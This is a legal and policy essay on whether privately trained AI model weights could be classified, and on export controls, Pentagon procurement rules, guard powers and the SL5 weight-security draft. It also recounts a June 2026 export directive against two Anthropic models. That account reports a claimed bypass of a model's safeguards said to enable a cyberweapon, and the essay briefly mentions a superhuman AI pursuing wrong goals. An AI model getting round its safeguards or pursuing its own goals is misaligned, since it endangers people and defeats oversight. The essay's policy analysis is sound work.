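Dangerous material alone does not explain which sites' guards have special authority. A stolen anthrax culture could kill many people, and federal rules require laboratories to secure the most dangerous germs. For those germs, security forces or local police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, or the barriers must hold an intruder until they do. This rule is better than the NISP's because it lets a laboratory match its barriers to its responders. But the rules do not give a laboratory's own guards any power to arrest or shoot.

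Government ownership better explains which guards have arrest powers. In these cases, all the contractor guards with federal arrest powers protect property that the government owns or controls, and section 161A does not give such powers to guards at private reactors and fuel plants. But guards at Army ammunition plants also protect government property, and section 797 gives them no power of arrest. Protecting government property therefore seems to be nearly necessary for a federal arrest power, but not sufficient.

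Every peacetime case of federal special authority in the table involves an express statute. Under premise 4, the powers would come with the secrecy rules, without Congress having to mention guards at all, but the record contains no peacetime example of that. When Congress or a state legislature wanted certain guards to have machine guns or make arrests, it passed a law about those guards. Even then, the NRC took many years to put section 161A into effect.

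Protecting secrets has sometimes been one reason for such a law. The clearest case is the Central Intelligence Agency Act, which lets the agency's director designate personnel to carry firearms inside the United States for purposes that include protecting classified materials and information. An advocate of armed protection for AI could fairly cite it as evidence that Congress considers some secrets worth protecting with armed guards. But the agency's guards needed the statute even though its files were already classified. The law also applies to a government agency protecting its own secrets, not to a private company with a commercial product.

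### Nuclear sites are also cleared sites

Facility clearances may also contribute to guards' authority. BWXT and the weapons laboratories hold clearances or similar approvals as well as uranium, and the guards with the most authority tend to work at the sites with the most secrets.

Commercial power reactors are the best test, because they have the dangerous material and the same access to section 161A but ordinarily little or no need for classified information. Much of their security planning involves "safeguards information", which the NRC describes as sensitive but unclassified. Several reactors have preemption authority. The thousands of facilities that hold only a clearance cannot apply for it, because the four classes in § 73.15 do not include them. An application must identify the facility, radioactive material or other property that the guards will protect, but it does not have to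 show that anything there is classified.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also regulates armed guards and facility clearances separately. Part 73 of its rules covers the protection of plants and materials, including guards and weapons, while Part 95 covers facility clearances and classified information. The NRC's June proposal would cut Part 95 down to what is unique to the agency and otherwise refer companies to the NISP rule. It would delete the section on protective personnel, which duplicates that rule, and leave the provisions on armed guards in Part 73. It would also remove electronic devices from Part 73's definition of contraband because they raise "an information security concern rather than a physical security concern".

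Secrecy and physical protection do overlap in practice. In 2000 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered BWXT to add protective measures, after an analysis by a government office that studies nuclear threats. The public could not read the order because it contained classified information, but its legal basis was § 73.46, a rule about protecting nuclear material, according to the commission's *Withdrawal of Classified Confirmatory Order* (2022).

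The special authority of BWXT's guards depends on the site's uranium rather than its classified designs for naval fuel. If BWXT shipped all the uranium away and kept only the designs, it would still need its facility clearance, safes and alarms. But it would no longer be a Category I facility, so it would lose the basis for its guards' preemption authority and would no longer have to plan against the design basis threat. If the government instead declassified the designs and left the uranium in place, the guards could keep their preemption authority. An AI developer whose only classified asset was a set of model weights would be in the same position as BWXT without the uranium.

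## Whether privately trained weights can be classified

Comparing an AI developer with BWXT assumes that the government could classify the developer's weights, which was premise 1 of the inference. That premise is probably false under the current rules for weights that a company trained with its own money. The government could make it true, but would generally need the company's agreement or an act of Congress.

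Presidents have written most of the law on official secrets. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* names the Atomic Energy Act as the most notable exception. The rest of the system depends mainly on the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which is still in force. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026), which oversees the system, reminded agencies in March that the order governs how they handle classified information on AI systems, and the NISP rule still cited the order in July.

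### The order's four conditions

Under section 1.1, an official may classify information only if all of these are true:

1. The official has original classification authority, which is the power to make information secret in the first place.
2. The US government owns the information, produced it, had it produced, or controls it.
3. The information falls into one of eight categories listed in section 1.4.
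4. The official determines that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The government could easily find an official with the authority to classify weights. The president, the vice president and agency heads have this authority and can delegate it in writing to other government officials. A developer's security chief cannot hold it, so a company cannot classify its own weights.

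The categories of information that can be classified are broad. One covers "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", and another covers the development of weapons of mass destruction. A model that can find flaws in military software or help design a pathogen would easily fall within them.

Describing the damage takes more thought. An official might write that a foreign intelligence service would run the stolen model against American networks without the developer monitoring its use. For a Top Secret marking, the expected damage must be "exceptionally grave". The argument is weaker if anyone can already download a model of similar ability, and it weakens with time. The order requires a date or event for declassification, normally within 10 years and at most 25, with narrow exceptions. Officials must declassify the information earlier if it stops meeting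 the standards for classification, which could happen to weights within a few years.

Section 1.7 also prohibits officials from classifying "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". This protects a paper on the mathematics of learning more than the weights of a finished model, which are a product. Nor may officials classify information in order to restrain competition. Classifying one developer's weights while a rival kept selling would not by itself violate this ban, because it concerns the official's purpose.

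Developers train their models largely on public text, but this makes little difference to whether the weights can be classified. An official may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something they do not reveal separately and the compilation meets the order's other standards.

### Ownership, production and control

The hardest condition for privately trained weights to meet is that the government own, produce or control the information. A developer that paid for the computers, the data and the staff owns its weights, usually as a trade secret. The government did not produce them, and nobody produced them for the government, so they can meet the condition only if the government controls them.

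The order does not define "control", but its implementing directive does. Section 2001.92, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting and Definitions*, defines it as "the authority of the agency that originates information", or of that agency's successor, to regulate access to it. No agency originated a privately trained model, so under this definition no agency controls it.

An official who wanted to classify the weights anyway could argue for a looser reading of "control." The order lists "control" separately from "produced by or for," so it must cover something that phrase does not. And a government that can stop a company from sending its weights abroad does regulate access to them in the ordinary sense of the words. But the government restricts exports of many private designs, and this reading would let it classify all of them. The official also cannot rely on the control that classification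 itself would bring, because then the condition would never exclude anything.

The order's definition of "information" is another obstacle, because it covers only knowledge and documents that the government owns or controls, or that were produced by or for it. Purely private weights therefore do not meet the definition.

The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020), the NISP rule, sets a stricter test in § 117.13 for companies that already hold clearances. The test applies when a contractor creates something outside a classified contract and thinks it may need to be classified. The contractor must protect the material and submit it to the interested agency, which has 30 days to decide under the order. To be eligible for classification, the material must incorporate classified information the contractor had already received. The government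 must also own the material at least in part, control it, or have produced it or had it produced. Commercial weights trained on public and licensed data fail both requirements, even if the developer has a Top Secret clearance and a large Pentagon contract.

A company might struggle to enforce these limits in court, because the order creates no enforceable rights. A contractor that disputes a classification has to complain to the agency and can then appeal to an interagency panel. But the order gives the government little power over a company that ignores it. Its sanctions apply to federal employees and to the government's contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. The government would need a statute to stop a developer with no such tie from running its model. The Espionage Act is the obvious candidate, but it protects information "relating to the national defense", and courts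 have generally looked for evidence that the government itself kept the information secret.

A president could sign a new order that omits the condition about the government's interest. Officials could then classify private weights without contradicting the order. The new order would still not bind the company directly.

### Four kinds of weights

| Weights | Government's interest | Could an official classify them under the order? |
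|---|---|---|
| Trained under a government contract | A company produced them for the government | Yes, if the other conditions hold |
| Commercial model fine-tuned on classified data | The data are already classified | Yes for the altered weights, no for the originals |
| Commercial model that the government has licensed | Permission to use a copy | Probably not |
| Purely private model | None | No |

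An agency that pays a company to train a model can classify the result even if the company keeps the commercial rights under the contract, because the government can classify what is produced for it without owning it. Mixed funding would cause disputes, because if an agency paid for only the last tenth of a training run, the developer could reasonably say that it had produced most of the model for itself. Partial government ownership is enough under Section 117.13, which sets no minimum share.

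Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new data. Models sometimes memorize passages from their training data, so fine-tuning on secret data could make the new weights secret while the original weights stayed unclassified, as in the Los Alamos example. The developer could not then move the new weights to its unclassified systems, because anyone with both sets could subtract one from the other and recover the changes, which depend on the secret data. ISOO also forbids agency personnel to enter classified information into AI systems connected to unaccredited environments. The fine-tuning would therefore have to be done on a classified network, such as the one at Los Alamos.

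A license to use a commercial model is like a license for a spreadsheet program. The agency can classify its questions, the answers and its own tests of the model, but the weights still belong to the developer. A license could also give the agency a say over who else sees the weights. That would strengthen the argument that the government controls them, although no agency would have originated them. Few developers would agree to such a term for a product they also sell to other customers.

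### How the government could acquire an interest

The government could satisfy the ownership condition by buying the weights, but a developer that depends on one family of models would demand a very high price. It would be cheaper for the government to contract for a separate version, or for the next model before training starts. The developer could then keep its commercial models out of the arrangement.

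If the developer refused, officials might turn to the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president steer private industry for the national defense. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that the act allows the government to make purchases and put its contracts ahead of other customers' orders. An agency could try to use a priority order to make a developer train a model, whose weights would then be produced for the government. But the regulations let a company reject orders for things it does not supply, and the developer's existing weights would remain private.

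The act's recent history also suggests a more modest role. During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies used priority orders to get masks and ventilators made sooner. No president has used the act's power to allocate materials and facilities since the end of the Cold War. LawAI concludes that a full system for overseeing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. The act is also temporary. The version LawAI examined ran only until September 2025, so any plan that relies on the act depends on Congress renewing it.

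The government may also take private property for public use if it pays just compensation, but the president generally needs authority from Congress. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, even during a war. A president who seized a data center to classify its contents would face the same objection.

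### Born secret

Congress has already imposed secrecy on some private information in which the government has no interest. The Atomic Energy Act treats data about designing nuclear weapons, making nuclear material, or using that material for energy as "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified them. The data are restricted whoever created them, and no official has to classify them first. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Executive Order 13526 leaves these rules in place, and § 117.13 refers to an Energy Department regulation on Restricted Data that private parties generate.

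The best-known test is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The writer Howard Morland had used open sources and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees to work out how a hydrogen bomb functions. When the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish his article, the government sued to block it. The government conceded that much of the information was public but argued that explaining certain concepts together for the first time was dangerous. A federal judge issued a preliminary injunction, with some reluctance. The government dropped the case months later, after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

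Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, apply the doctrine to AI. They argue that a model that explains how to build a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced the answer together from public sources. The weights themselves might be born secret if the public can retrieve the information from them. If the developer keeps the weights private and can filter the answers, perhaps only the forbidden outputs are secret. Zhang and Henderson therefore see more risk for developers who publish their weights, since users can remove the safeguards.

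This is the best legal route to secrecy for a privately trained model, because the government would not have to buy anything or persuade the developer to sign anything. But it is narrow, because the act does not cover biological weapons or cyberattacks, which are at least as prominent among the worries about AI. Zhang and Henderson suggest that only the weights "attributable to the nuclear information" might be secret, but a model usually spreads what it has learned across many weights, so nobody could simply separate the secret weights from the rest. A developer would do better to remove sensitive nuclear material from the training data and block the relevant answers. If that worked, there would be no reason to keep the rest of the model secret.

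### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to private work, including inventions in which the government has no property interest. When someone applies for a patent and the government believes that disclosure would be "detrimental to national security", it can impose a secrecy order. The Patent and Trademark Office then withholds the patent, and the inventor may not reveal the invention until the government lifts the order. The inventor can claim compensation. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) counted 5,680 orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2016, of which 121 were new that year. Most of them covered inventions developed with government support.

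A developer can avoid the Invention Secrecy Act by not applying for a patent, and it would rarely want to patent its weights. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that AI progress comes mostly from better data, more computing power and accumulated know-how, not from the definable inventions that patents protect. Copyright does not fit weights either, because a mathematical process produces them without a human author. That leaves trade secret law, which protects weights only while the developer keeps them secret. The act could at most suppress an occasional patent application on a training method.

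### The case for a new statute

Both laws show that Congress can impose secrecy on private information. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider the Atomic Energy Act a ready precedent for AI. In their analogy, chips are the fissile material of the future and "algorithmic advances are the nuclear science". They argue that governments usually act after a disaster, as when the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, but that an AI system that surpassed human intelligence and pursued the wrong goals might leave no chance to recover and write better rules. They also want to keep dangerous methods from hostile actors and valuable ones from rival countries.

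The historical evidence cited for secrecy comes from the years before the Manhattan Project, when the physicist Leo Szilard and others withheld their own results from publication. One unpublished paper indicated that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Secrecy worked in this case, but the secret was a single measurement that a small group of scientists agreed to keep. AI developers share their methods among thousands of employees, who change jobs often.

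The proposal is also mainly about research. To control finished models, Mark and Scher would use a licensing system that requires a developer to show its model is safe before training or releasing it. Arnold's plan for AI secrecy would cover the models as well as the methods. Mark and Scher think either policy would need new legislation, because under the major questions doctrine courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic and political importance.

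A statute on weights would have to specify which models it covered and which official decided. Congress would probably be cautious about adding a new kind of secret. In an essay on overclassification, the Knight First Amendment Institute urges Congress to define "damage to the national security" strictly and to penalize agencies that habitually classify too much. Agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions for 2017, along with 49 million decisions that applied earlier ones to new documents. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) has published no government-wide count since then because the agencies' data were so poor.

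### Speech and prior restraint

The First Amendment would be one of the main obstacles to such a statute. Courts are most suspicious of a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech before it happens. Mark and Scher accept that a ban on publishing AI research would be a classic prior restraint. To defend it, the government would have to show that the speech posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The judge in the *Progressive* case thought the design of a hydrogen bomb met this standard. A paper on more efficient training would be much less likely to meet it, because several other things would have to happen before anyone came to harm.

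Lawyers disagree about whether weights are speech at all. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights function primarily as instructions for a machine. An essay in Lawfare argues instead that language models are models of expressive activity, which gives them a clear claim to be treated as pure speech, with the strongest constitutional protection.

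The closest precedent does not settle the question. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a license to publish his encryption program. A district court held that source code was speech, and a Ninth Circuit panel agreed in 1999 but limited its reasoning to source code, which people can read. The full court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Rozenshtein's distinction seems more persuasive for raw weights, which nobody can read as an argument, but no higher court has adopted it.

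*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that, whichever side is right, any licensing system for weights include First Amendment protections. The usual model is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, which requires a quick decision, proof from the censor and prompt review by a court, none of which ordinary classification provides.

A ban on publishing weights would hardly hurt a developer that already keeps them private. The developer's better claim concerns what the model writes. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that a company exercises editorial control when it selects training data and shapes a model's guardrails. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* is more skeptical, because a chatbot can offer an opinion that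 its user and everyone at its developer would reject, which makes it odd to treat the answer as a message from one person to another. Barthold's argument would give the developer and its customers a serious case if classifying the weights shut down a public chatbot, but they would have little to complain about if the chatbot stayed open.

### Compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under this clause, so weights probably can be too. Under the tests Musser describes, a regulation that eliminates all economically beneficial use of property may automatically be a taking, though judges disagree about whether this test applies to anything but land. Otherwise, a court weighs the loss of value, the owner's reasonable expectations when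 it invested, and the character of the government's action.

Musser addresses laws that force companies to disclose their secrets, whereas classification would keep the weights secret but might stop the owner from earning money with them. A court might find no taking if the developer could still sell access, but the loss would be close to total if it could sell only to the government. A developer that trained its model after Congress passed the statute would have a weaker claim than one that had already spent the money, because it would have known the risk.

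Congress could reduce the legal risk by creating a way to compensate the weights' owners. In *Monsanto*, the Court accepted a system in which pesticide companies had to arbitrate the value of their data before they could sue. An appeals court later struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose their formulas and had no such system. The government might also argue that it need not pay for an emergency measure, but that argument would be hard to sustain if the weights stayed classified for ten years.

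### Who would lose access

To see classified weights, an employee would need both a clearance and a need to know. The order ties need to know to "a lawful and authorized governmental function", so a cleared engineer who wanted to make a commercial chatbot faster would have trouble showing a need to know unless the statute or a contract allowed for commercial work.

Foreign citizens would be the worst affected. They generally cannot hold a personal clearance, and the limited access the NISP rule grants them in rare cases does not extend to Top Secret. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure overstates the loss because it includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad, but losing even a fraction of these researchers would hurt AI developers.

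An export-control letter had a similar effect in June 2026, when it led Anthropic to suspend access to two models, including for its own foreign employees. The government lifted that restriction after about two weeks, but classification would normally last for years.

Just Security recommends vetting employees according to their access. Most would need only a basic check, and the strictest scrutiny would go to the few who can move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. Classification could follow the same approach by restricting the weights to a small cleared team while everyone else used the model through an interface. California law gives job candidates a right to see certain background reports, so it is hard for a company to check discreetly for ties to foreign intelligence. Clearance investigations would have an advantage over this private vetting because the government does the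 checking and can keep the sensitive findings to itself.

### Secret weights with public outputs

A developer with classified weights could keep its commercial business only if the government let it sell the model's outputs. The law allows this. Agencies write classification guides that list which facts about a subject are secret, and a guide could make the weights Secret while leaving ordinary answers unclassified. Military encryption already works similarly, since the key may be Top Secret while the encrypted message is sent over an open radio channel.

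But a model's answers reveal a good deal about the model, whereas cryptographers design a cipher so that its messages reveal practically nothing about the key. Musser describes distillation, in which an outsider collects a model's answers and trains a smaller model to imitate them at far lower cost. A foreign customer could therefore obtain part of the secret's value by paying for the service.

An official would also have to explain why theft of the weights would gravely damage national security when strangers can use the same model every day. A reasonable answer is that the developer can supervise its customers but not a thief. As Just Security points out, a thief could also study the weights to build a competitor. So it makes sense to guard the weights more closely than the outputs, but how much more dangerous theft is than ordinary use depends on how well the developer's safeguards work.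 If users can easily get around them, keeping the weights secret protects much less.

Serving customers with a classified model would be a practical problem, because a computer has to hold the weights in memory while it exchanges text with the internet, and classified information normally stays on government-accredited networks kept apart from the internet. Agencies already use special gateways to pass limited data between secret and open networks. A developer would need gateways that let questions in and answers out without releasing the weights. It would also need government approval at every data center that served the model, including those it rents from other companies.

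## Controls on weights that stop short of classification

A government could use weaker instruments than classification to get AI developers to protect their weights better, such as export controls, purchasing rules and voluntary agreements. Developers could also copy the secrecy rules on their own. Most of these options would cause less trouble than classification for foreign staff and public chatbots. Their effect on armed protection depends on whether they require any physical security at the site and whether they give guards any powers.

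### How export control reaches weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which commercial goods, software and technical knowledge need a license to leave the country. The classification order requires the government to own or control weights before they can be classified, but BIS's Export Administration Regulations apply to private property without that condition.

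Sending a file of weights to a server abroad is an ordinary export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's home country. An engineer on a work visa is a foreign person under this rule, but a lawful permanent resident is not.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export control because they are the technology itself. Ordinary customers never receive them, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees.

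In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added an entry to the regulations specifically for weights, category 4E091, which covered the unpublished weights of the largest models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a new regulation formally removed 4E091 on November 19, 2026. The text of that regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), notes that the government never enforced the Biden-era rule. The new regulation deals mostly with chips, including those in overseas data centers that sell computing power to Chinese companies.

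BIS can control a particular model even if no export control category covers weights. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it privately inform a company that a certain transaction now needs a license. Just Security reports that the Commerce Department has used these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A letter takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment.

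### The June 2026 directive

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received such a letter about its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The models were unavailable by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets.

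The two sides disagreed about the reason for the order. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company reviewed what it believed was the report behind the order and said the technique found only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. According to Rozenshtein's summary, David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown that the bypass could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

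Commerce eased the restrictions in stages. Tech Policy Press quotes a later letter that let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, along with approved organizations and their foreign staff. On June 30 the department lifted the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

It is doubtful that the order was fully lawful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a person who uses a chatbot never sees its weights, architecture or source code. The user sends a question and gets an answer, which looks more like buying a service than receiving technology. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the rules did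 not already cover it.

The deemed export rule does not cover a finished program, even though engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, work backward from it to the source code. Harvard Law Review argues that there is no good reason to treat access to a chatbot more strictly, even if Commerce replies that customers can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers.

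Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to develop a cyberweapon that the regulations cover. Harvard Law Review objects that the letter named the two models and did not identify any such answers. One of the provisions the letter cited also concerns military intelligence users in a short list of countries, not all foreigners. A company sued over the order on June 23, a week before Commerce lifted it, so the courts had little time to settle the matter.

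These doubts are much weaker for the weights themselves. If BIS sent a letter that covered only access to raw weights, a developer would probably have to obey it.

### What an export license does for a building

Export rules require a developer to keep controlled technology away from foreign employees who have no license. Companies commonly do this with badge readers, separate servers and restricted rooms. But the regulations set no general standard for the walls, alarms or guards at an American company's own site.

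Export controls are also less strict than the secrecy rules about who may be in the building. BIS explained in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because nothing has been revealed. A company would therefore probably not need a license to let a guard who is a foreign citizen patrol past servers that hold controlled weights.

BIS can attach conditions to a license, so it could in principle require a guard force at a data center abroad before allowing a developer to send weights there. The condition would not apply to a developer that kept its weights in the United States and away from foreign staff, because it would not need the license.

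The Export Control Reform Act lets designated Commerce Department officers carry firearms and make arrests when they enforce the export laws. It does not give these powers to a company's guards, even if they protect technology whose smuggling those officers would investigate.

The R Street Institute objects that export controls work only at physical chokepoints, because inspectors track goods by serial number. Weights that leave over a network do not pass through customs. A thief who sent them abroad would commit a second crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, but that penalty is unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence officer who never enters the United States.

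### Controlled unclassified information

The government also has a category for sensitive information that is not classified, called controlled unclassified information (CUI). It replaced a confusing collection of labels, such as "For Official Use Only", that agencies had put on their own documents. The name might suggest that CUI covers any valuable information that ought to be controlled, including weights.

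Section 117.3 of the NISP rule uses a narrower definition. Information is CUI only if it meets both of these conditions:

- The government created it or possesses it, or someone else created or possesses it on the government's behalf.
- A law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to restrict how people handle or share it.

The definition also excludes information that a private organization keeps for itself, so a developer's commercial weights are not CUI. The exclusion fits the category's purpose, which is to make agencies and their contractors treat government information consistently. Without the exclusion, hospital or bank records might become CUI merely because a law protects their privacy.

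However, if the Army paid for an unclassified model to plan supply routes, the model's weights might be CUI. An agency's unpublished report on a commercial model's weaknesses might also be CUI when the developer received a copy, but the model's weights would not be.

Putting privately trained weights under export control would not make them CUI. "Export controlled" is an official category of CUI, but information in that category must still meet the first condition, and privately trained weights do not.

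Even for the Army's weights, the physical requirements would be modest. Contractors must generally limit entry to authorized people, escort visitors, record who enters and monitor the building. A locked door can be enough of a barrier. There is no equivalent of the 15-minute alarm response required for some Top Secret material. The Defense Department imposes these duties through its contracts, which do not change what a guard may lawfully do.

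### Secret tests and public models

Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government early access to their most capable models. The benchmarks the government uses to assess those models are classified, but the models' weights are not. The order also states that it does not create a licensing requirement. (The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, sent the same month, imposed a license requirement under a different law.)

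Testing a model with classified questions does not make its weights classified. Answering the questions leaves the weights unchanged, so they contain nothing from the test. Training the model on the questions could make the new weights classified, but it would also invalidate the test.

If a developer kept copies of the benchmarks, one drive in an approved safe might hold both the questions and the scores. As with other classified work, the NISP rule would not apply to the data center across the road.

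### Security as a condition of purchase

The Pentagon can also ask for better security when it buys AI. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, and to put that framework into its contracting rules. Section 1512 directs the department to adopt a security policy for the AI systems it uses itself, covering dangers such as tampering and the extraction of models.

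Section 1513 comes closer than the NISP rule to what advocates of stronger protection want. It covers physical security, and its definition of the technology to be protected includes model weights, classified or not. A developer usually sells the Pentagon the same model it sells everyone else, so a contract clause based on this section might also apply to the commercial data center where the developer keeps its own copies. The Pentagon would have to decide whether to require protection for every copy of the model or only those used for its own work.

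The department could require armed guards under such a clause, as it can for companies that store its missiles. The guards would have only the powers that state law gives them. A developer could turn down the contract if it found the terms too expensive.

### A private version of the secret room

Developers can adopt a security standard without waiting for the government to impose one. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project, is working out how a company could reach Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest of RAND's security levels. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, states that current best practices at AI developers fall short of SL5. It predicts that, on the present course, AI will be able to automate AI research before developers reach that level.

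In March 2026, the task force published its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The standard is meant to defend against an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 experts over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The acknowledgments include security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that a developer could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

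Its basic unit is the "weight enclave", a group of computers with direct access to the weights. Each enclave is in a single building and has no connection to outside networks. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so a thief who defeated every other network defense would still need an impractically long time to send out the weights. If a model's weights took up two terabytes and the limit were one megabyte per second, the transfer would take about 23 days. At a tenth of that speed, it would take almost eight months.

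A cap on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying out a drive. The draft also requires larger transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted physical media, so the developer would be sending couriers out with copies of its weights. Encryption would protect a stolen drive as long as the thief did not get the key. Better network defenses give attackers more reason to attempt physical theft, which makes the draft's physical rules important.

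Those rules come largely from the government's standards for SCIFs. The draft makes three substitutions:

| In a government SCIF | In the SL5 draft |
|---|---|
| Classified information | Weights and other secrets that the company chooses to protect |
| Government personal clearances | The company's own vetting, in five levels |
| Accreditation by a government official | Accreditation by the company's chief security officer or site security manager |

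Much of the construction carries over unchanged. The protected area needs continuous walls, floor and ceiling, shielding against stray radio signals, motion sensors, and entrances with two interlocking doors so that nobody can follow someone else in. Only employees with the highest level of company vetting may enter without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times.

Thiergart and colleagues also copy the alarm times. Responders have 15 minutes to arrive if the material is locked in approved containers and five minutes if it is not. The five-minute limit would presumably apply to running servers, even at a site whose outer layers of security would allow a domestic SCIF 15 minutes. Responders would usually have to be on the site or next door to meet that limit.

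The draft does not specify who these responders are, whether they carry weapons or what they should do if they find an intruder. Human guards appear only in a quoted note from the federal catalog of security controls, about regulating the number of people in an entrance. (Elsewhere, "guard" sometimes means a device that filters network traffic.) This is a gap because the draft lists physical intrusion among the possible attacks, although a first version that covers only slow preparations could reasonably leave staffing until later.

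### Where the private version needs the state

Vetting is the main task that Thiergart and colleagues doubt a company can manage alone. Employees would fill in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the long form for government clearance applicants. The company would check the answers against sources it can lawfully use, and for the two highest levels it would interview the employee and their references. It would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

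A company cannot search intelligence files to find out whether an applicant has met a foreign spy. Privacy laws in California and Illinois also limit how closely it can monitor its staff. The draft therefore suggests that developers may need classified contracts, arrangements to share information with the government, or a new statute. Government cooperation might also give developers better encryption equipment and access to a program of trusted chip suppliers.

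The draft leaves open whether self-accreditation is worth much. A company's security chief has a conflict of interest, because refusing to approve a building may delay a training run that the rest of the company wants. Government inspectors do not have this conflict, but the Pentagon's inspectors already struggle to visit the facilities they oversee. An outside auditor might be a good compromise.

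The draft's list of areas that may need government help does not include the use of force. A company can write its own vetting form and appoint its own accrediting official, but it cannot give its guards the power of arrest or permission to hold weapons that the state forbids. Later versions will have to address this limit if they cover armed attacks.

### Four ways to govern AI security

Someone also has to make developers follow whatever standard emerges. Mitch and colleagues at RAND studied how other American industries enforce security and compared four approaches.

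| Approach | Who must comply | Main sanctions | Security achieved, in RAND's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by the government | All developers of high-risk models | Fines and suspension of operations | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers that want federal customers | Loss of the authorization | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Developers that join | Loss of the certificate, public disclosure | Medium to low |
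| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | None | Low |

The burden on the industry follows the opposite order, heaviest in the first row and lightest in the last two. Facility clearances resemble the second approach because both bind only companies that want government work. A company that doesn't seek that work can ignore both, however dangerous its models are.

RAND's ratings are informed judgments rather than measurements. Its researchers interviewed 17 people, few of whom worked for AI developers at the time. They found too little public data on security performance to establish which regimes protect their industries best.

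The case studies show how a regime can fail after it is set up. The electricity industry's reliability rules were voluntary for years, and some companies did not fully follow them. Congress made such rules enforceable in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the American grid's history. The health department at one point had only 60 investigators to protect medical records, while complaints rose. An AI security agency with strong legal powers could also be short of staff, especially if it had to compete with AI companies for experts.

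The chemical industry's former rules are the closest of these cases to guarding a private building. From 2007, the Department of Homeland Security required high-risk chemical plants to meet performance standards, including standards for deterring, detecting and delaying intruders. Congress barred the department from rejecting a plant's security plan merely because it lacked a particular measure, so the department could not insist on armed guards if the plant met the standards another way. The program gave the plants' own guards no federal powers. Its legal authority expired in 2023, so the department can no longer enforce it.

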